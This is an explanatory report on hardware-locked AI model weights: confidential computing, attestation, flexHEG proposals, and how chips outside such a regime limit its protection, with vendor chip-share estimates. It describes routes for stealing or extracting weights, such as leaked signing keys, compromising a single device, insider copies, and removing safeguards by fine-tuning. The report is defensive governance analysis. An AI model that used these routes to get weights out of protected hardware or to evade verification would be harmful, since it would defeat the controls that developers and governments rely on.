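# Chips outside the lock: how non-participating accelerators limit hardware-locked AI model weights

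## What is a hardware-locked weight regime?

In a hardware-locked weight regime, an AI model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) stay encrypted in storage and in transit, and the decryption key goes only to chips that can prove they will enforce certain rules. The rules might come from the company that owns the model, a government that licenses it, or an international agreement. They might require that the model run only in known data centres or only with its safeguards in place. Cloud companies already sell a version of the lock to protect trade secrets and private data, but its use for AI governance is still a proposal.

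### Files and keys

Model weights are valuable, but they are stored as ordinary computer files. OpenAI calls them "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files" in a security proposal covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. In mid-2025 the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion of these numbers, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from Anthropic and the AI security firm Pattern Labs. At one byte per number, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

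To run a model, a computer turns the input into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, in an order set by the model's architecture. The arithmetic doesn't depend on who trained the model or who owns the machine, so anyone who has the weights in readable form (plaintext weights), knows the architecture and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer finding out. Suitable hardware usually means accelerators, which are chips specialised for this arithmetic, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres.

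People who want enforceable rules for AI often focus on chips, partly because chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world, whereas hardware is physical and its owner can keep others from using it. The relevant chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and their supply chain depends on a few firms. A hardware lock is meant to give the owner of a model's weights some of the control that a chip's owner has over who uses the chip.

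Encryption makes the attempt possible because the guardian can protect a key instead of the file. Without encryption, the guardian has to protect every copy of the file indefinitely against a theft that leaves the original in place. Once the file is encrypted, it can sit in ordinary cloud storage, since nobody can read it without the key, and the guardian has only a short string of digits to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and put the key in a key management service, which performs decryptions on request and does not hand out its own master key. Access then depends on authorization under the service's policy rather than on "knowing the key". The guardian can log, refuse or withdraw a permission, which is hard to do with a secret that someone has already learned. Withdrawal affects only future requests, so it does nothing about a copy that somebody has already decrypted and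 taken.

The arrangement also fails if an attacker can change the policy. In one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's scenarios, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and edits the policy to give himself access. Following a RAND report on weight security, they conclude that protected hardware should generate the key itself and never release it if the model is dangerous enough to attract state-backed thieves.

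### How the lock opens

The weights have to exist in plaintext somewhere in the machine while the model runs, because chips can't yet compute efficiently on encrypted weights. If they could, the developer would never have to release a key. Homomorphic encryption allows such computation in principle, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference (running a trained model).

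The lock confines the model's weights to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read, and in which the usual debugging tools do not work. A TEE can also produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of what code it is running.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for the whole sequence. With a list of approved chips added, as a governance regime would need, it runs like this:

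1. The developer encrypts the finished weights with a data key and puts the encrypted file in storage. In the common arrangement a second key, which stays inside the key service, encrypts the data key.
2. The operator of a data centre starts a loader program inside a TEE. As the machine boots, the hardware computes fingerprints (hashes) of the boot process, the operating system and the program.
3. The hardware signs those fingerprints with a private key of its own. The resulting attestation also contains a fresh public key, which the TEE has made for this session.
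4. The key service checks the signature and compares the chip and the fingerprints with the approved list. If they match, it encrypts the data key so that only this session's TEE can open it, and sends it over. The operator's other software relays the message without being able to read it.
5. The TEE recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the model. Answers leave the TEE and the weights stay.

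Commercial products follow the same order of events. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, a vendor's account, describes a system that releases the key only after attestation succeeds and decrypts the weights only in the TEE's encrypted memory.

The scheme depends heavily on the signature in step 3. If a chip's private signing key leaks, an attacker can forge attestations and request the data key for a machine with no protections. Even a genuine attestation establishes only which program is running, so people must read the program's code to determine whether it keeps the weights inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the parties to audit the loader's source and, ideally, to compile it independently and compare the results with the published program.

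Ordinary processors (CPUs) have had TEEs for years, but large models run on accelerators, which are separate hardware. An accelerator with its own TEE can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them in its private memory. Engineers can also connect an accelerator without a TEE to the CPU's TEE, but the weights then travel between the two unencrypted, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn is "not airtight".

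### From trade secrets to treaties

This kind of service is known commercially as confidential inference. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer the underlying technology on their clouds. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apple, Google and Meta run such AI services in production, and gives about 70% odds that OpenAI and Anthropic will launch their own by mid-2027. The demand comes from companies that want to run a model on someone else's machines without revealing it to the owner, and from users who want to keep their questions private.

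In these products, the model's owner chooses to lock it. Training normally happens outside any TEE, so the developer has a plaintext copy before the weights are first encrypted and may keep it afterward. A governance regime would have to bind the developer as well, which demands much more of the hardware.

Some proposals from 2024 mainly served the interests of model owners. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) addresses both model theft and responsible use. It distinguishes soft locks, which make a stolen model perform badly on unauthorised hardware, from hard locks, which tie the model cryptographically to a particular platform. In its security proposal, OpenAI likewise called for weights that only authorised GPUs could decrypt.

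A fuller governance version, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), came in August 2024. The concept originated with David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) includes the option of requiring that weights be usable only on "(specific) other flexHEG-capable devices". Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describe how that might work in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report from the same month. Once a model's training had used more than some threshold of computation, the hardware would block the weights from leaving the chip unless it had first encrypted them for other approved chips. Any flexHEG chip could be allowed to decrypt them, so that the public could use the model freely with its safeguards still attached. Petrie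 and colleagues expected it to be more common, however, to allow only chips belonging to the developer's partners or customers to do so.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device with two main parts, an AI chip and a small auxiliary computer called the guarantee processor, which share a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it inspects the data going in and out and encrypts what leaves. It can encrypt weights with the public key of one particular recipient device, so that no other device can decrypt them. If the enclosure's sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign its claims. Some versions would then permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Rules would arrive as firmware updates,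 and the people setting up the regime could require several governments to sign each one. The 2024 report calls this an extended form of confidential computing. The main extension is that the enclosure is supposed to resist even a state that has physical possession of the chip.

The 2024 memo held that rules enforced on the chip would remove the need for central chip registries and even for human inspections. By April 2025, in the first of three reports for ARIA, Petrie and colleagues thought early versions would in practice need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns which device. In the third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that a regime could do without a register only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and able to block every violation, and if chips without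 the mechanism gave nobody reason to worry. They consider it very unlikely that all these conditions will hold when anyone first relies on flexHEGs in earnest.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for frontier AI development, is the most explicit about who would hold the key. Under its "model locking" scheme, researchers could train and test a model, but deploying it elsewhere would require a key from an oversight body. That body might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators, and the scheme could require several parties to authorise a release jointly. The paper acknowledges that the lock would not stop a developer from misusing its own model internally.

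None of this is close to routine. The same paper described flexHEGs in mid-2025 as "not yet available". The 2024 memo had aimed at compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, and a team was then building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second ARIA report, estimate how long the real thing would take if manufacturers built it into their chips:

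- 1 to 4 years to change all the leading accelerator designs, which they call a rough estimate;
- a further 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace the old one in frontier development.

The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. Retrofitted parts or new firmware could arrive sooner but would be somewhat less secure.

Research funding has so far been modest in ambition compared with the task. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) opened a funding round for feasibility work, and Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a dedicated, publicly backed programme. It remains an open research question how to ensure that code and weights together run only on approved chips, under a licence that the chip itself verifies. There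 is also an institutional gap, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats open attestation standards across hardware vendors as necessary for hardware governance that does not simply concentrate power in whoever runs it.

### Chips inside and outside the lock

A participating chip can prove its identity and state, keeps decrypted weights inside a protected area, and appears on the regime's approved list. Any other chip that can run a model is non-participating. It may be too old to have the necessary hardware, or its maker may have left that hardware out. Even a new chip with every required feature is non-participating if its owner refuses to join. The flexHEG literature makes much the same distinction. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 of guaranteeable and non-guaranteeable chips, and Aarne and Petrie write of non-flexHEG chips.

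Chips differ enormously in power, so a bare count of them says little. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. The usual yardstick is peak speed on 8-bit numbers:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

A thousand chips with half the H100's peak speed count as 500 H100e. The unit measures arithmetic speed but not memory, so two stocks of chips with the same H100e can differ a good deal in which models they can hold and how fast they run them.

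The 2024 memo lists all its options on the condition that they are "implemented in all high-performance AI accelerators". A cap on the size of training runs needs this condition because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden training on chips that do not enforce the cap. With a weight lock, what an outside chip can do depends first on whether the weights are encrypted. No chip, participating or not, can use encrypted weights without a key, but any chip with enough memory can use plaintext weights.

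## If the weights are encrypted, why do other chips matter?

Non-participating chips can do harm with a locked model only if someone obtains the weights in plaintext and has enough of these chips to run them. Extra chips can't make up for a missing key, because no realistic amount of hardware can guess a modern one. Plaintext weights are almost useless to someone without the hardware to run them, but that person can pass them on, so the hardware of anyone who might receive them also matters. The amount of hardware needed depends on the model's size and on how many copies the holder wants to run.

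Copying a leaked file costs almost nothing, but running it takes hardware that costs money and draws power. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a thief who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. That cost rises when developers improve a model by having it do more computation per task. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord also argues that weights would become less worth stealing, but this assumes that training runs stop growing at about the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Stolen weights still need chips even if training runs keep growing.

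Plaintext weights can come from several places. The developer usually has a copy from before the first encryption, plus partly trained versions saved during training. An employee with legitimate access may take a copy, or a key-holder may approve a release that the rules forbid. Outsiders may break into the machines that serve the model, and someone with physical possession of a participating chip may defeat its protections. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security firm Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) and others, warns that even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights.

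### An outside thief

Suppose a criminal group copies the encrypted file from a developer's cloud storage but doesn't get the key. The group can't read the weights, no matter how many outside chips it owns, so the lock protects this file as well at 10% coverage as at 99%.

If the thieves get plaintext instead, the lock can't stop them, because they don't need a key that someone could refuse to give them. They can also change the model. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which a relatively small number of training examples removed a model's safeguards and left its abilities intact. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that such further training (fine-tuning) typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. A 2024 RAND report concentrates on weights because they embody a developer's whole investment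 in data, algorithms and computing. A thief with readable weights gets the result of that investment, and only hardware limits its use.

### A party that holds its own keys

Suppose two governments agree to keep their most capable models locked to listed chips, and one secretly wants to run a model in a facility that inspectors never visit. That government has options a thief lacks. If it controls the key service, it can add its own machines to the approved list. If its developer trained the model before the agreement, or outside protected hardware, the government may have kept a plaintext copy, which it could run without a key.

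The lock still keeps foreign thieves, customers and most data-centre staff from running the model. It offers little protection against the government itself beyond the government's own promise, because the government holds the key.

The governments could split control of the key so that neither could release it alone. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor manages keys by default in today's TEE-based systems, and they think more secure hardware may need a different arrangement. Ansari reviews a related idea, a "two-person rule" under which several parties would have to sign before a large training run could start, and rates it speculative. No prototype exists, and designers have yet to settle who should sign or what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. Splitting the key also wouldn't protect against a plaintext copy made earlier. Preventing such copies would require training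 the model inside hardware that never lets readable weights out, as Petrie and colleagues proposed for flexHEG chips. This would protect only models trained after the hardware arrived.

Data-centre security has a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, considers confining a model's weights to the data centre that trained it. For another country to rely on this, the security would have to stop insiders who work for the country running the data centre from taking the weights out. Commercial security normally assumes that the owner wants to keep the weights in. The catalogue therefore suggests that countries work together on security, with continuous monitoring.

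### A developer that never uses the lock

A developer can also train a new model entirely on non-participating chips. The developer then has the plaintext weights from the start, so the lock has no effect and hardware is the only constraint.

Training a large model takes far more hardware than running one copy. Petrie and Aarne note that in 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s over 56 days. The H800, which Nvidia could sell in China under the export rules of the time, is a version of the H100 with about half the chip-to-chip bandwidth. So a developer with good engineers may need several times fewer chips than another developer used.

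The number of chips needed to train a given model also falls over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. A stock of uncovered chips that is too small to train a given model when a regime begins may therefore be large enough a few years later, even if it doesn't grow. The chips also don't have to be in one place. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a state splits a training run of 100,000 H100s across 20 sites. If this raised the cost by 30%, the authors think a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

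Aarne and Petrie accept that the lock alone can't deal with chips outside it. Stopping weights from leaving approved devices would create "a kind of logical wall" around a trusted group of chips. To govern frontier development, they would combine the wall with separate checks, which don't rely on the hardware, that nobody is doing large training runs outside it. They also point out that a developer can't release a secretly trained model to the public without revealing that it was trained. That may be reassuring about companies, which usually want customers, but less so about a military or intelligence agency, which can use a model without telling anyone.

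*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division. One part of its framework covers checking that a state's declared computing follows the rules, and another covers finding undeclared computing, including hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. A hardware lock can help check declared computing, but it provides no information about chips that its operators don't know exist.

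Distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another model's answers, produces this kind of outside model too. The imitator doesn't need the original's weights, so distillation bypasses the protections that American companies have paid for, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) observes. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model. Distillation also saves the imitators' scarce computing power, because American hardware produces the training material, but they still need some chips of their own to train and run the imitation. Gekker and colleagues describe this leakage through a model's outputs as an open problem for many uses, even when the weights are in highly secure hardware.

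### One device or thousands

Aarne and Petrie distinguish attacks on flexHEG devices by how many devices the attacker would have to compromise:

- Breaking rules on AI development would take a large number.
- Breaking rules on deployment or fine-tuning could begin with a few, though violations on a larger scale would take more.
- Extracting a powerful model from the protected hardware might take only one.

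Petrie and Aarne likewise write in the companion technical report that an attacker might need only one device to steal data, but would need thousands or millions to escape licensing restrictions.

An attacker needs many compromised chips to evade a limit on training, because each one adds only its own computing power to the forbidden run. But a single compromised chip can be enough to leak the weights if the rest of the system still trusts it, because it can receive the weights and pass on a readable copy, which can then be duplicated any number of times.

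Inspections work much better against an attack that needs many devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test a random sample of newly made devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker has slipped *n* compromised devices into production, and inspectors sample a fraction *p* of all devices, the chance that at least one compromised device lands in the sample is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at one in a thousand, the chance is 0.1% with a single compromised device, 63% with 1,000 and above 99% with 5,000. Aarne and Petrie would also guard against a single compromised device by assigning finished devices to customers at random, so an attacker couldn't count on receiving the bad one. That doesn't stop an owner from tampering with a good device after delivery.

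Ansari's case for tolerating imperfect hardware has the same problem. A state with specialised laboratories can open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one by one. The survey therefore recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, over unbreakable hardware. This standard is sensible for rules that take thousands of chips to violate, but much weaker for keeping weights secret. The state has to open only one device, and it may have copied the decrypted weights elsewhere before an inspector finds the damage.

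Petrie and Aarne's own test is that breaking the system should cost an attacker more than the attacker gains. That test is harder to pass because defeating one device gives the attacker the whole model.

Outside chips make a single extraction much more useful, because a state that has extracted a model can run many copies of it on hardware that never had a lock. If there were no outside chips, the state would first have to defeat the rules on more participating chips. A developer who trains a model on outside chips doesn't have to compromise any device.

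### Three claims about custody

A government that assures another that its weights are secure might be making any of three claims, which call for different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The file has not moved | Strong security and monitoring at the data centres that store it | Someone took a copy before the monitoring began |
| Only listed chips can decrypt it | Control over the keys, sound attestation, and listed chips that resist tampering | Someone has a plaintext copy, which needs no decryption |
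| No usable copy runs elsewhere | Evidence that no plaintext exists outside, or that outside hardware is too scarce to run it | Someone runs a copy on a scale too small for the checks to detect |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents closely related claims as ways to learn where all of a model's inference is happening. According to the paper, countries might be able to confine weights to their data centres within one to five years. It raises a concern about relying on listed chips alone, since a physical attack could extract a chip's private key unless the manufacturer had substantially hardened the chip.

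Only the claim that no usable copy runs elsewhere depends on chips outside the regime. The number of gaming cards in the world greatly affects whether somebody could be running a copy, but not whether a file has left a building or which chips can decrypt it.

A government could support that last claim in two ways. The first is to show that no plaintext copy exists outside the lock, but no inspection can rule out a copy on a portable drive somewhere. The second is to show that there isn't enough outside hardware to run a copy. This is also hard, but inspectors can at least try to count chips.

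For the hardware argument to work, participating chips have to do more than protect encrypted files, because a chip that only did that would still run a stolen plaintext copy. The catalogue describes a stronger measure, in which nearly all AI chips would run only models approved by an international authority. It estimates that this would take two to six years and calls it very difficult even if the model needs more than 64 leading chips. If the model can run on consumer hardware, controlling all of that hardware is probably infeasible, according to the catalogue, but controls on data-centre chips could still be effective if consumer hardware ran the model much more slowly.

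### Does sound encryption make coverage irrelevant?

One objection is that if the encryption is sound, nobody outside the regime has readable weights, so it doesn't matter how many chips they own.

Some of the literature supports the premise. *The Open-Weight Paradox* holds that research systems already show how to protect weights on current hardware, without special governance chips. One of its examples, DistilLock, runs a company's model inside a protected area on a customer's device, so the customer can use it to train another model without seeing the weights. Aarne and Petrie reason similarly when they suggest exempting gaming GPUs from oversight. They write that malicious actors could use such cards for fine-tuning and inference, but would be unlikely to obtain a powerful model's weights if flexHEGs protected them.

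The objection is right about a thief who has only an encrypted file. A company that trusts its own staff and only wants to keep its model from competitors can spend its money on the lock and ignore coverage. The objection is less convincing about states, which could attempt sophisticated physical attacks on chips they possess. Ansari notes that designers of confidential computing generally leave such attacks out of scope.

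For a treaty partner, a sound lock also requires more than an unbreakable cipher. Every component has to work, no insider can have taken a copy of the weights, no copy can survive from before the agreement, and the other government has to handle its keys honestly. The partner can test the cipher and inspect some of the hardware, but it has no good way to check for old copies, and the agreement is supposed to remove the need to assume the other government is honest. The partner will want assurance that holds even if one technical safeguard fails or one key-holder is dishonest.

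Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that a state doesn't have to rely on just one. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. A limit on outside hardware could similarly back up a weight lock by restricting what anyone could do with the unencrypted weights after a leak.

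How much this backing helps depends on what the partner fears. Baker and colleagues set out to oversee computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months at a time, the scale of frontier training and mass deployment. A shortage of outside chips is a second barrier if the danger comes from a secret training run or from thousands of copies working at once. But if a single running copy could do unacceptable damage, the outside stock would have to be too small to run even one. No government could plausibly verify that for a model that fits on widely available hardware, so the partner would be relying almost entirely on the weights never having leaked.

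## Which AI chips can enforce the lock today?

Among data-centre accelerators designed outside China, only Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are known to have their own TEE. They make up a little under two-thirds of the AI computing capacity that the main chip designers have sold since 2022. Most of the rest comes from AMD's GPUs and the chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own clouds, all of which rely on protections elsewhere in the machine.

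Vendors use "confidential" and "attested" for several different arrangements. A weight lock requires the accelerator to protect its own memory while the model runs and to sign a statement about its own state. A server with a TEE only in its CPU can pass attestation even though its accelerator does neither, and the decrypted weights then sit in accelerator memory that a privileged insider may be able to read.

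### Support by vendor

In 2024, *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* compared ten AI chips and found a TEE on only two, Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 and H200. Nvidia's older A100, AMD's MI300, Google's TPU v4i, and the Cerebras and Groq chips had none. In early 2026, the blogger elsiejang1 reviewed public documentation for the accelerators that American frontier developers use in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Nvidia had added the feature to its Blackwell chips by then, and no other vendor appeared to offer it on the chip itself.

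The table combines the two surveys. Its last column gives each family's share of the computing capacity sold from 2022 to late 2025, calculated from estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Chips | TEE and attestation on the accelerator? | What protects the weights | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | No | Nothing on the chip | 2% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes, since July 2023 | Access controls on GPU memory; no support for large training runs | 27% |
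| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | As Hopper, plus encrypted traffic between GPUs; early support for large training runs | 37% |
| Nvidia Rubin | In neither survey | In neither survey | None yet sold |
| AMD Instinct | No | Encrypted link to a TEE on the CPU | 6% |
| Google TPU | No | Secure boot on the newest TPU; TEEs on the host's CPU | 18% |
| Amazon Trainium, Inferentia | No | Isolation and attestation on the host machine | 7% |
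| Microsoft's and Meta's own chips | In neither survey | In neither survey | Not counted |
| Cerebras WSE-2, Groq | No (2024) | Nothing on the chip | Not counted |

Since 2024, AMD's GPUs have become able to work with SEV-TIO, an extension that brings devices plugged into a server inside the protection of the CPU's TEE. The CPU and GPU authenticate each other and encrypt their connection. But the GPU still has no protected area, so the weights are only as safe as the CPU's TEE and the link. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had recommended this kind of bridge between CPU and GPU only as a fallback.

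Google's TPU v7, also called Ironwood, has secure boot, controls on debugging access, and a root of trust, which is a built-in component that anchors checks on the chip's software. It lacks memory encryption on the chip, according to elsiejang1. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and said it might be added to the roadmap if demand grew. Google DeepMind had already listed TPUs with confidential computing in the highest security level of its safety framework in May 2024.

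Amazon relies on Nitro, the system that isolates its cloud customers from one another and from Amazon's staff. Nitro can verify that a machine is running trusted software before anyone decrypts the weights, but its protected enclaves have historically worked only on the CPU. A customer who rents Nvidia GPUs from Amazon can combine Nitro with the GPU's own TEE, while one who rents Amazon's Trainium chips has to rely on Nitro alone.

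Nvidia's history gives a rough idea of how long a competitor would need. Nvidia began its research around 2019 because a single customer asked for the feature, and shipped it in July 2023. A vendor that started in 2026 and took as long would ship in about 2030, although it could learn from Nvidia's design. Those four years or so are near the slow end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to four years for changing the leading accelerators.

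Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, has only just reached customers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Whatever security features Rubin chips have, they make up very little of the existing stock.

### How much computing runs on other chips

Adding up the H100e in Epoch AI's quarterly sales table gives Nvidia a 63% share, Google 17%, Amazon 10%, AMD 6% and the Chinese company Huawei 4%. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the group has since used Amazon's disclosures to cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. That correction lowers Amazon's share to between 6% and 7%, and raises Nvidia's to 66% and Google's to 18%.

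Epoch AI estimates these numbers from company revenue, analyst reports and media coverage. In most of its ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. The totals leave out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, but Epoch AI says both companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

If every Hopper and Blackwell chip sold by late 2025 were included in a regime, coverage would be about 64%. That figure includes about 2 points from the H800 and H20, versions of Hopper for the Chinese market that neither survey lists separately. The uncovered stock would be about 6.3 million H100e, of which Google, Amazon and AMD supplied 5.3 million. For comparison, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e for all its research, training and services in December 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users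 explorer* (2026).

Maximum coverage is lower if models must stay inside the lock from training onward, so that training leaves no plaintext copy. Hopper chips don't support confidential computing for large training runs, and Blackwell chips are only beginning to. Even if Blackwell's support were complete, coverage for training would be at most 37%.

Companies are still adding custom silicon in large volumes, so buying newer chips will not make it disappear. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's chips added 976,000 H100e, against 2.96 million for Nvidia, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That was about 22% of the capacity added that quarter, higher than Google's share of the accumulated stock. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third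 quarter of 2026, totaling 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter across the whole market has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, TPUs still made up roughly 20% to 30% of new capacity. So Nvidia's lead probably didn't widen, and a regime that relies on TPUs aging out will have to wait a long time unless Google changes their design.

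Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have mostly stayed in those companies' own data centres, so they are less likely than Nvidia's GPUs to end up with an unknown buyer. This may partly reassure regulators who trust Google and Amazon, but Epoch AI expects Google to sell TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, from 2026.

### One model on several kinds of chip

A developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip has to release the key to all of them. Anthropic, for example, trains and deploys its models on Trainium and Inferentia, TPUs, and Nvidia GPUs. In November 2025 it became the first frontier developer to partner with all three big American cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

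Custom chips make up a large part of this fleet. Jacob Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips and will use up to a million TPUs. A million Trainium2 chips come to about 670,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total compute use in December 2025 at 1.19 million H100e (range 842,000 to 1.72 million). The comparison is loose because Peake's figure is a few months newer and may include other generations of Trainium, but perhaps half of Anthropic's capacity was on accelerators without a TEE. In their design paper, Anthropic and Pattern Labs prefer accelerators that have one.

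Every chip in such a fleet receives the same weights, so a thief has to defeat only one design and can pick the easiest. elsiejang1 likewise concludes that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre.

The weakest design actually sets an upper limit on security, because each additional design gives the thief another chance. Suppose a model runs on *k* designs, that a thief who tries to break design *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that the weights leak is then:

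1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

In an invented example, the lock has a 1% chance of failing on a GPU with its own TEE, 5% on a GPU bridged to a CPU's TEE, and 20% on an accelerator with only host-level protection. The chance that it fails on at least one of them is about 25%. Making the best chip perfect would lower that only to 24%. Removing the worst chip from the fleet would lower it to about 6%.

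A developer can choose to run its most sensitive models only on chips with a TEE. elsiejang1 thinks this restriction gets harder to maintain as fleets become more varied. It is also expensive, because the most capable models tend to be the ones customers want most, and a developer that confines them to Nvidia's chips has to use much of its other hardware for less valuable work.

The people who write a regime's approved list face the same choice, with more at stake. If they list only chips with their own TEE, Google would have to stop running locked models on TPUs. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of TPUs. If they also list TPUs and Trainium, coverage rises by about 24 percentage points, but anyone who can get past the host machine's defences can take any model approved to run there.

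The list is also getting harder to write because AI developers are using chips from more vendors. OpenAI, which called in 2024 for weights that only authorised GPUs could decrypt, announced deals with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025 to supplement its Nvidia fleet. Cerebras now runs some of OpenAI's inference. In September 2026 Broadcom's chief executive told investors that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. With each new vendor, the key service has to trust another company's factory and signing keys.

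There is also no American government standard that the list could use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has published guidance on hardware security since 2021, but its latest document on TEEs covers CPUs and virtual machines and dates from February 2023, five months before Nvidia shipped the first GPU with a TEE.

### Three ways a chip can fall short

A non-participating chip may lack the feature, may have it but not use it, or may use it but be too weak to enforce the lock. Each case needs a different remedy, so a regime that treats these chips alike will misjudge how hard it is to make them participate.

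The A100, TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs lack the protected memory that the lock needs. Not counting Huawei's chips, they account for about 32% of the capacity sold. New software can make the host machine more secure, but it can't add protected memory to a finished chip. Baker and colleagues accept that a regime built on chip security features may have to replace insecure chips. Partly for this reason, they also propose external monitoring devices, some of which inspectors could attach to existing hardware.

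**The feature may be off or unapproved.** Owners can run Nvidia's GPUs without confidential computing. The feature became generally available only in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 930,000 H100s by then. Epoch's figures count chips by model, not by security setting, so the 64% ceiling describes what owners could do with their chips, and actual use must be lower.

A chip can also have the feature on but be missing from the approved list. Its owner may have refused to register it, or the regime may have removed a whole batch after a signing key leaked. These chips already have the necessary hardware, so bringing them into the regime depends mostly on incentives and law. Owners can withdraw them just as easily. An owner who switches the feature off loses access to new locked models, but the chip keeps all its computing power and can run any plaintext weights the owner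 has.

Ansari divides adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states. An H100's security features can be strong enough against one of these and too weak against another.

Hopper has several known weaknesses. It protects GPU memory with access controls but does not encrypt the contents while the model runs. Some of the data that coordinates the CPU and GPU stays readable, and the timing of memory transfers could reveal information. A company that mainly fears a dishonest administrator at its cloud provider might accept these weaknesses, because the access controls are meant to stop such an administrator.

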